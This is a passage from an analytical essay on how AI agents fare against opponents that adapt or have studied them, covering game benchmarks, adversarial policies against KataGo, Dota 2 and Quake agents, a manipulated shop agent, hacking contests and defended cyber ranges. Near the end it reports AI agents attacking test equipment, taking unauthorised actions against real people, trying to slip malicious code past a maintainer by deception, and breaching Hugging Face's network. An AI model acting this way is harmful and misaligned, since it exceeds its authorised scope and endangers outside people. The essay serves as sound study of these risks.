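The model that improved most was the one that read its opponent's code least often, so frequent reading wasn't enough to win. But each pair played only ten tournaments, and changes of this size could be due to chance. Both models could also read each other's code, so a gain for one was a loss for the other. The experiment can therefore show which model benefited more from this access, but not whether seeing an opponent's code is useful in itself.

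In GENSTRAT, by contrast, the stronger models exploited an opponent almost perfectly when they could read its program. Those programs were fixed, and the opponents had no such information about the models. In Core War, the available code was from the previous round, and the opponent could change it before the next match.

### A ladder of human programs

Yang, Lieret and colleagues also tested models against fixed human programs. They ranked 58 programs for RobotRumble, a battle between teams of robots, and 264 for Core War. A model started with a copy of the weakest human program and had seven rounds to beat each opponent and move up to the next. Its score was the rank of the best program it beat in five runs.

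GPT-5 mini ranked 57 out of 58 in RobotRumble and 260 out of 264 in Core War. Sonnet 4.5 ranked 43 and 205. If the ranks run from weakest to strongest, as the paper's appendix states, GPT-5 mini climbed almost to the top of both ladders.

The paper's other statements are hard to reconcile with this reading. It reports a substantial gap between models and human experts, and a model order that broadly matches the main contest. With the appendix's numbering, the order is nearly the reverse. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models in the main contest, but the highest score on the ladder. If rank 1 were the strongest program instead, the order would nearly match, and GPT-5 mini would have beaten only two programs in RobotRumble and five in Core War.

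The rules for moving up are also unclear. The main text requires a model to win most of its seven rounds, while the formula in the appendix requires only three wins. Both versions require it to win the last round. Until this is clarified, the ladder scores are poor evidence for either side. The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program, which could be true under either numbering if that program was stronger than any that Sonnet 4.5 reached.

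### Sudden changes of strategy

People and models have also faced opponents that change strategy partway through a game. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

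After the opponent switched strategies, the best model recovered in an average of 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but only ten people took part. This result contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that models adapt worse than humans.

The payoffs raise another problem. Against opponents that didn't switch, the model reportedly cooperated 81.4% of the time and earned 4.25 points a round. Even if the opponent had cooperated every time, the model could have earned no more than

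$$0.814\times 3+0.186\times 5\approx 3.37$$

At least one of the two figures is wrong, unless they cover different rounds or use different scales. The comparison between people and models is therefore too unreliable to show who adapts faster.

The switch also came in the middle of the game regardless of how the model had played, so the test measured how quickly a player notices a change. An opponent who was learning from the model would have timed the switch based on the model's play. Singh and colleagues found that the models gained wins more slowly against classical strategies that did adapt, and they suspect that such strategies can exploit patterns in the models' play.

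### Small models with a memory

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) looked for learning within long matches. They tested three small open models, from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, on five games of hidden information, including two miniature forms of poker. The opponents, which did not change during the test, included a player that always bets, an equilibrium player and a program trained through self-play.

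In some runs, the models had no memory of earlier hands. In others, they received a running summary, either alone or with a transcript of recent hands. The runs with memory lasted 2,000 hands, and the researchers repeated each ten times. A player that was learning should have come closer to a best response over time. In all 30 combinations of model, game and type of memory, the results were too uncertain to show whether this happened.

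Memory did make the models' play less rigid. Without it, OLMo always made the same choice in the simplest poker game whenever it had the same legal moves, whatever card it held. With the summary and transcript, it did so at only 29% of its decisions. Memory reduced such repetition in nine of the 13 combinations of model and game where it could have.

Less repetitive play isn't necessarily better play, so this may not be learning. Kingston and colleagues also point out that any longer prompt might have made the models less repetitive, and they didn't test that by adding text of the same length with no history in it. When they added a little randomness to how the models chose their answers, the number of clear reductions in repetition fell from nine to four.

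The researchers also asked the models what they believed about the opponent's hidden cards or other secret information, then checked whether each move was a best response to that stated belief. Without memory, the models chose a best response between 39% and 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random choices. One possible explanation is that the models assumed different opponents in the two cases, since the question about beliefs described a careful opponent and the request for a move described none.

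Noticing an opponent's habits helps a player only if it acts on them. Kingston and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 correctly predicted that an opponent would alternate between two choices, but failed to choose its own moves accordingly. A model with the same weakness could appear to have missed a pattern it had noticed. GPT-4 and these small models are much weaker than current leading models, so their failures are limited evidence of what the best systems can do.

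### A hundred hands of poker

Larger models have played poker under conditions that make an opponent's habits unusually easy to learn. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in blocks of 100 hands. Throughout each block, a model could read the full history of earlier hands. After every hand, it also saw both players' private cards, even if one of them had folded. Poker players normally don't see those cards after a fold, so they can't be sure whether a bet was a bluff.

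The models were instructed to start from sound equilibrium play and depart from it when they saw a weakness to exploit. As in GENSTRAT, the players swapped seats and played each sequence of cards a second time. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000.

The organisers measured winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets. GPT-5.2 did best, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and o3 came second with 29.7. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. A player who folded every hand would lose at most 75, because the forced bets average three-quarters of a big blind per hand. GPT-5 mini would therefore have lost less by always folding, but it did not fold often enough, even with access to the full history.

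Grok 4 came third with 27.1, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It made up for its losses by winning heavily against weak players, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. It may have found its opponents' weaknesses and adjusted. But it also played unusually aggressively, re-raising 57% of the time when an opponent opened the betting, and playing that way in every match could have beaten weak players without any learning.

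Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report average winnings over whole blocks, which don't show whether a model learned during a block. A model that learned should do better in its last hands than in its first, unless its opponent learned just as fast. It should also do worse if it loses access to the history. The organisers have published the game records, so other researchers can compare early and late hands without running new matches.

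Skill at poker also didn't carry over neatly to the other games in the project. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ratings at chess and at Werewolf, a game of secret roles and persuasion, but came eighth out of ten at poker. A model's strength against one kind of opponent in one kind of game may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do in another, even when it has a hundred hands to adjust. In GENSTRAT, however, the rankings were much more consistent from game to game.

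## Opponents who have studied the agent

We can't tell from a model's average winnings at poker how it would do against someone who had spent weeks looking for its worst mistakes. The best evidence comes from Go, where programs have been far better than any human for years, but one of the strongest loses nearly every game to a program that most amateurs could beat.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

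In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 128 visits a move, the 2022 version was probably already better than any human.

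Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary began with a random network. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but couldn't see the network's inner workings. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Unlike a program in self-play, it learned only from its own side's moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so the researchers started it against older versions with no search and moved it to stronger opponents whenever it was winning often enough.

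A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary was trained with about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

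The researchers repeated the training against a patched version of KataGo, this time using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger to the ring, and typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

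With 4,096 visits a move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary, even without the extra rule. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a very good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had missed its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A player without an exploitable weakness would win at least half its games against any opponent, averaged over the two colours, but KataGo won fewer than 3% against the adversary. By that measure KataGo is almost as exploitable as a program can be, although its average strength is far beyond any human's. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody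 had exploited either weakness before.

The 97.3% comes from an adversary that had practised against KataGo for a long time. When it started, it lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then tested it against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are far below 97%, but they are still remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, because even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so it kept predicting the wrong replies.

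People did much better with the same idea. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then used its plan without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo set up by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. The plan worked for him against Leela Zero too, and other people have used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Unlike the frozen adversary, a person who understands why the ring works can adapt the plan to whatever the program does.

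### Attempts to repair the weakness

David Wu, who created KataGo, quickly began training it against the ring attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which the attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

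Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more serious defences would work. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had practised more on ring positions. They also trained the 2022 network for nine rounds, alternately improving the defender and the attacker. Finally, they built a new program around a transformer, because Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small patches of the board.

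| Program under attack | Defence | Visits a move | Games the retrained adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from two newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
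| Transformer program | A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the adversaries had different amounts of training and more visits make a program harder to beat. But every defended program lost a large share of its games to a player it should have beaten easily.

In the nine-round experiment, the defender soon beat each new attacker more than 95% of the time and kept beating the old ones. The next attacker then changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it, and often started winning again. Humans find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the network learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

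Practice on rings also did not fix other kinds of weakness. One adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, at 512 visits, by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it.

The defences did make attacks harder. A separate adversary, trained against the nine-round program with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so defending against a known attack takes relatively little computation. But the defender has to stop learning before the last attacker starts. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is trying to learn its weaknesses, but they didn't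 test any.

Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the peer-reviewed version of 2025, in which the newest target was the KataGo network of May 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack, and describes a faster way, with no training, to look for weaknesses in game-playing agents. Nobody seems to have published a successful defence of a Go program or a new attack on one since, so we don't know how KataGo's 2026 networks would do against a new adversary.

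### OpenAI Five against the public

Few people have the computing power to train an adversary. Two older projects tested what weaknesses human players could find in AI agents on their own, given some time.

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that trained for ten months, mostly by playing itself. It played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OG had tried to exploit the program's weaknesses.

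OpenAI then let the public play against the agent from 18 to 21 April, to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. The agent played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. These wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those games, it won 99.0%.

Most of these games were played by teams that had faced the program few times, if at all. GamesBeat reports that the average team played between two and three games, and that players spent an average of about two and a half hours against the program. According to WIN.gg, OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, so its policy stayed fixed.

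There are some signs that people improved. Player.One reports that the first human win came only after 459 games. If people had been equally likely to win every game, the chance of waiting that long would have been about 7%, so the delay is suggestive but could easily be luck. The 42 human wins were also spread unevenly among 29 teams, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that a single team won ten of them. That team may have found a weakness and returned to it, or it may have been very good. We would need its game-by-game results to tell which.

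OpenAI (2019) mentions that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both beat strong professionals in private before losing matches to professionals in public. Professionals may have learned from earlier games, but OpenAI also kept changing its program between matches, so these results don't isolate the effect of that learning.

Despite its record against the public, OpenAI Five could also lose badly. Soon after the event, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with their final settings, using about a fifth of the computation they had used for OpenAI Five. It won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The second agent hadn't specialised in beating OpenAI Five, and probably won because it was a better Dota 2 player. So a program can be highly exploitable without a strange blind spot like KataGo's, just because much stronger play is possible.

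### Six hours on one map

In Quake III Capture the Flag, two teams in a maze or a landscape each try to steal the other's flag and carry it home. Players can send opponents back to their base by "tagging" them. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained thirty agents by having them play with and against each other on randomly generated maps (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018).

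Forty people with experience of this type of game then played seven games each in randomly mixed teams, on maps that neither they nor the agents had seen. Nobody told them which of the other players were agents. These games were among the players' first against the agents. Teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags a game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even those mixed teams had only about a 5% chance of winning.

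The researchers also asked two professional games testers to look for a strategy that would beat the agents. The testers could talk to each other, and the two agents they faced did not change. On one complicated map that the agents hadn't trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, mapped those routes, and coordinated their flag runs to avoid them.

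When the map changed for every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. They had mostly learned how the agents behaved on one particular map, which helped much less on others. They still won more often than the ordinary players, but they were professionals who could plan together, so studying the agents may not explain the difference.

The agents also reacted faster and aimed better than humans, hitting 80% of the time compared with 48%. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did. On the fixed map, the testers beat the agents despite having slower reactions because they knew where the agents would go.

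### A shop that people could talk to

Language-model agents work mostly in conversation, which gives people another way to look for weaknesses. In *Project Vend* (2025), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic set up the project with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The agent had to keep the shop in stock, set prices and avoid going bankrupt.

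In the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Employees amused themselves by talking the agent into selling things, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent new tools and opened shops in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business became profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent. The agent also tended to be too friendly without strict guidelines.

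As with KataGo, good average performance did not ensure resistance to manipulation. A shop can be profitable because most customers just want a drink, even if a determined customer could get goods for almost nothing.

These results could understate or overstate how badly an agent would do against an enemy. The employees were playing around, and someone who wanted to bankrupt the shop might have done more damage. But Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, and an agent working against people would have less reason to give them discounts. The profit figures also cover several months and combine customers' first attempts with later ones, so we can't tell how the agent did at first encounters. Both phases used models from 2025, and the several generations released since then may be harder to fool.

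### Repeated tries on a frozen target

Someone who accepts premise 3 has a good reply to these examples. KataGo's adversary, the Quake testers and probably the shop's customers had many tries against a target that changed little or not at all in the meantime, and they lost almost nothing when a try failed. An opponent meeting the agent for the first time has had no such practice, and the agent could also change its behaviour after the first attempt.

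The results support this reply, though its scope is limited. Opponents without preparation mostly lost. Likewise, language models played predictably in generated card games, but this hardly mattered in a single deal against a stranger. A person playing KataGo for the first time, in a single game and without knowing about the ring, would probably lose.

The reply depends, however, on the first encounter also being the opponent's first chance to learn about the system. The Go expert had prepared beforehand. He studied games against one program and used what he learned to beat others, including some that were built separately. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop a method on a system that anyone can download, then use it on one that nobody outside the company can inspect. This may be easier still with language models, because companies sell access to the same model that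 their customers build agents on. A stranger can spend months learning how the model responds before encountering a particular agent built on it.

The value of such preparation depends on how similar the practice target is to the real one. The KataGo adversary that used the passing trick won over 99% of games against the network it had finished training on, but only about 22% against an older and weaker version. The original ring adversary won no games against a network with a little extra training. Someone who had prepared against last year's model might therefore find that the weakness had changed. Judging by how much better the expert did against other programs, a person who understood the weakness would have a better chance of adapting than a program that had only learned a sequence of moves.

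Practising against an agent also helps opponents less if the agent behaves differently in practice. KataGo plays the same way in practice games as in tournaments, but an agent that could recognise a test might change its behaviour, and its opponents would then have prepared for the wrong behaviour.

Opponents may need repeated tries to find a capable system's weaknesses, so it won't necessarily collapse at the first determined resistance. But they can make those tries on a copy beforehand, so the system isn't necessarily safe in a first encounter either. Its average strength is still poor evidence of how it will perform against opponents who have practised on a copy, and so is zero-shot success on fixed tasks or against unprepared opponents.

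## Hacking contests and networks with live defenders

Evidence from computer security is closer to real conflict than evidence from Go or Dota 2. The field also has a tradition of contests, which include both puzzles for an agent to solve and matches against a team that repairs its defences while the agent attacks.

### Two kinds of contest

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking competition in which teams score by finding hidden strings of text, called flags. It shares only its name with Quake III Capture the Flag. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a collection of security tests for AI, includes both main forms of the competition.

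In a puzzle-style CTF, often called Jeopardy-style, the organisers publish a set of separate challenges. A team might receive a program, a disk image or the address of a small server, and has to find the weakness that reveals the flag. Each challenge is a fixed task. It may be completely new, but nothing in it acts against the team. Other teams can outscore an agent, but they can't make its puzzle harder. The puzzle's author chose the difficulties in advance, as an oblivious adversary does, but wants somebody to solve it.

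In an attack-and-defence CTF, each team defends machines that have weaknesses. It has to repair those weaknesses and keep its services running while trying to break into the other teams' machines. The other teams are therefore reactive adversaries. People who notice a break-in and close the hole are learning opponents. A language-model agent can do this too, but if it remembers nothing afterwards, it is a fixed-policy opponent from one match to the next, like the rock-paper-scissors program Iocaine Powder.

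### Fresh puzzles

Old puzzles are a poor test because a model may have seen the solutions in training or look them up. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a practice network in which agents using Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 flags. The agents had found published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

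Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* by holding a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 challenges written for the event. While 95 people competed, the researchers ran AI agents on the same challenges in twelve set-ups, pairing each of four agent programs with each of three Claude models.

The best set-up scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, and only one human team did better. The set-up's model fees came to $96.32. These challenges needed several skills at once and were new to the agent, so the result is good evidence for premise 2.

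But this figure is for the best of twelve set-ups, and nobody could have been sure beforehand which one that would be. With weaker models, all the agent programs did about equally badly. The human competitors weren't elite either, since 34 of the 41 people who joined the study were undergraduates and 17 had never entered a CTF. They could also ask a language model for help, though Tang and colleagues think that poor prompts often held them back.

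The agents and the students found different challenges hard. For example, the agents struggled with some puzzles that required a lot of interaction with a running system, though people could manage them. An agent that has never seen a particular puzzle may still have practised similar ones, since researchers have built platforms for training models on hacking challenges.

Agents have done well on other puzzles too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them a year earlier.

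The longest competition record comes from CAI (Cybersecurity AI), a program from the company Alias Robotics that runs language models as hacking agents. Its developers entered it in five puzzle-style contests in 2025. Their paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), presents these contests as a series of victories.

| Contest | Teams | CAI's best rank during the contest | CAI's final rank |
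|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 | 6 | 21 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22 | 859 |
| Dragos OT | More than 1,200 | 1 | 6 |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 21 |
| Neurogrid | 155, all AI | 1 | 1 |

CAI finished first only in the contest that had no human teams. Its operators stopped it early in some of the others, which makes the final ranks hard to interpret. At Cyber Apocalypse, it competed for 3 of the 72 hours and still finished ahead of 89% of the teams. But early ranks favour a fast starter, and more time doesn't always help. At Dragos, CAI had solved nothing for more than three hours when its operators stopped it halfway through. Three human teams went on to finish 1,000 points ahead of it. People could also steer CAI during a contest, so it wasn't always working alone.

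CAI has solved new puzzles quickly, but its developers don't claim that it does as well against opponents. They warn that an agent that is good at capturing flags may fail easily against defenders who respond, and they want the security community to move to attack-and-defence contests.

### Matches between agents

In CAIBench, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report success rates of about 70% on tests of security knowledge and 20% to 40% in attack-and-defence contests. The opponent is only one possible reason for the gap. Answering a question takes one step, but breaking into a machine takes many, and agents often fail at one of them even when nobody interferes. The choice of agent program and model also changed the attack-and-defence results by a factor of up to 2.6. We therefore can't use the gap to measure how much a live opponent lowers an agent's success rate.

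Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defence under the same conditions. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, and all four agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

This gave 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

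| What the agent achieved | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the other team's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one weakness | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a weakness and kept every service available throughout | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody broke in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

In the first two rows, defenders appear to have a clear advantage, but it disappeared when Balassone and colleagues counted only the defenders that had also kept their services available. Defenders often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the weakness, which could do a real company as much damage as an intruder.

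Under the stricter definitions of defence, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant. With only 23 matches, the margin of error is wide, from a 14-percentage-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers, so the result doesn't show that the two were equal.

A defender may also repair a weakness that the attacker would never have found, so a repair does not necessarily prevent a break-in. In the match-by-match results, attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines that a defender had repaired and 5 of the 21 that no defender had repaired, so there is no sign that repairs kept attackers out. Some repairs may have come too late, and machines with easily found weaknesses may have been more likely to be both repaired and broken into.

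Twelve of the matches were draws. In ten of the eleven matches with a winner, the teams scored equally on attack, and the team whose services stayed available longer won. How much the agents disrupted their own side therefore decided most of these eleven matches.

Both agents faced an opponent that could react, but neither side used its chance to react very well. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, people sometimes had to redirect the agents, and a multi-stage break-in may take more than 15 minutes. Hack The Box has since closed this part of its platform, so nobody can repeat the matches there with a newer model.

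### Simulated networks with nobody on guard

A puzzle usually tests one skill, while an attack on a company requires dozens of steps across many machines. AISI tests whether agents can complete such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network, and the attack takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and the attack takes 7 steps.

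When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges.

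These results on long composite tasks are impressive, but the agents start with access to the network, and the networks are small and weakly protected. The networks have no active defenders and lack defensive tools that a real company would often have. Agents also face no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

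The agents completed more steps when AISI allowed them more computation, and AISI found no point at which this stopped. Without alarms, an agent can keep trying things until one works. On a guarded network, each extra attempt would be another chance for somebody to notice, and the extra time would also help the defenders. The ranges are fixed tasks, so the success rates measure what an agent can do when nobody is monitoring the network.

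AISI came closer to testing models against a guarded network when it used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. The models found some real weaknesses, mostly when people put more work into directing them, and the monitoring system flagged some of their activity. But the exercise was meant to improve AISI's security, and AISI doesn't give a success rate for attacks that its staff were trying to stop.

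In July 2026, AISI repeated that its ranges lacked defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences. No post title on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 announces results from such a test.

### The same networks with defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested an AI attacker on four simulated networks, first with no defenders and then with AI defenders. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, while the defenders used either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model called alias2-mini.

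Two of the networks came from an open-source collection. On these, the attacker had an hour to capture flags, and the researchers tested defending a single machine as well as the whole network. The other two were unpublished exercises, one based on a company and the other on military intelligence, and the researchers counted the machines the attacker fully controlled. The defender started half an hour before the attacker, with a map of the network and administrator access to all of it, while the attacker had to discover the network for itself.

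| Network | Defence | What the attacker captured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | One machine defended | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | Every machine defended | 0 of 6 flags |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | One machine defended | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | Every machine defended | 0 of 30 flags |
| Company exercise | None | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours |
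| Company exercise | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines in 12 hours |
| Company exercise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines in just under 5 hours |
| Military exercise | None | 16 machines in about 48 hours, over several sessions |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 machines in 7 hours |
| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 machines in just under 5 hours |

The zeros for the two flag networks are the most important results here. The researchers tried two ways of defending every machine, with two models, on both networks, and the attacker captured no flags in any of the eight runs. A single agent in charge of the whole network did this for between $1.31 and $6.41 in model fees. As a defender, alias2-mini did as well as Opus 4.6, although it hadn't captured any flags on these networks as an attacker. On this evidence, an agent that succeeds on an undefended network can fail completely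 when somebody defends it.

Defending only some of the machines hardly helped. When one machine in thirty had a defender, the attacker used the others. The paper's abstract says that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range leaves out several of the defenders' poorer results. With one machine defended, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and it took 85% of the machines in the company exercise when alias2-mini was the defender.

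The complete defences also disrupted service, which the scores don't measure. On the 30-machine network, the defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable. Balassone and colleagues would have counted that as a failure, because customers and staff couldn't have used the servers either. A company might accept an hour of this to protect its data, but it couldn't operate that way for long. We don't know how many flags the attacker would have captured if the defenders had had to keep the servers available.

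It's also unclear how much the defenders adapted. They typically finished their first round of repairs within 15 minutes, whereas the attacker had needed more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag without a defender. The attacker may therefore have mostly faced a network that was already secured, which is more like a harder fixed task than an opponent that learns. Researchers could separate the effect of early repairs from that of adaptation by having a defender secure a network and then removing the defender before the attack starts.

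The company exercise gives better evidence about adaptation, and there the attacker won. The Opus 4.6 defender noticed attempts to break in, blocked the attacker and changed passwords. But it neglected another part of the network, and the attacker got round the changes and took control. This took 12 hours instead of 4. The drop from 11 machines to 6 is weaker evidence that the defence worked, because an earlier session with no defender also ended at 6, after some of the machines crashed.

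This result supports premise 3, since the agent kept going against an opponent that was responding to it and eventually got through. The exercise had also never been published. But this is a single run, and the defender had made a serious mistake.

In the military exercise, the drop from 16 machines to 0 overstates the effect of adding a defender. The attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the 16, while the defended runs lasted 7 hours or less. In its first undefended session, which lasted about 4 hours, it took only 3. With alias2-mini as the defender, the attacker took none, even though most of the defences were in the wrong place. The researchers attribute the attacker's failure in that case mainly to the exercise's strong passwords and other protections.

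In the military exercise, Opus 4.6 detected the attacking agent after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours looking for another way in and never found one. This is one of the clearest examples of an agent failing against an opponent that reacted to it.

In all these runs, the defenders knew the network but had not studied the attacker, so they were not prepared opponents in the sense used here. The attacker also did not know how the defenders would behave. A defender that had practised against copies of Opus 4.6 might have done better. An attacker might also have gained from practising against a frozen copy of the defender, as agents did against archived student programs.

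No humans defended the networks, and people might have been slower than the agents or better at spotting the neglected part of the company network. The researchers come mostly from Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and worked with the company that supplied the two exercises. Both companies have an interest in showing that defended ranges are useful. The attacker was a model from early 2026, and several stronger models have appeared since, which defenders could use too.

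During development, attackers that the defenders had blocked sometimes attacked the equipment running the test, including the defender's computer, so the researchers had to add explicit limits to the attacker's instructions. Later in 2026, agents in other tests acted against people outside those tests.

### Two incidents in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which AISI ran seven models 122 times in total. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

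In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it. Another person suspected the same and opened the code only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no evidence of harm outside the test.

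As far as AISI reports, the maintainer was not expecting this agent. The agent failed against someone using ordinary caution, even after changing its behaviour when people publicly questioned the code. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier. A more tired or trusting maintainer might have accepted the code.

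The other incident began with a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company announced on 16 July that an AI agent system had entered part of its internal network. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) attributes the attack to an OpenAI model that was taking a security test, with no human directing it. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the agent carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

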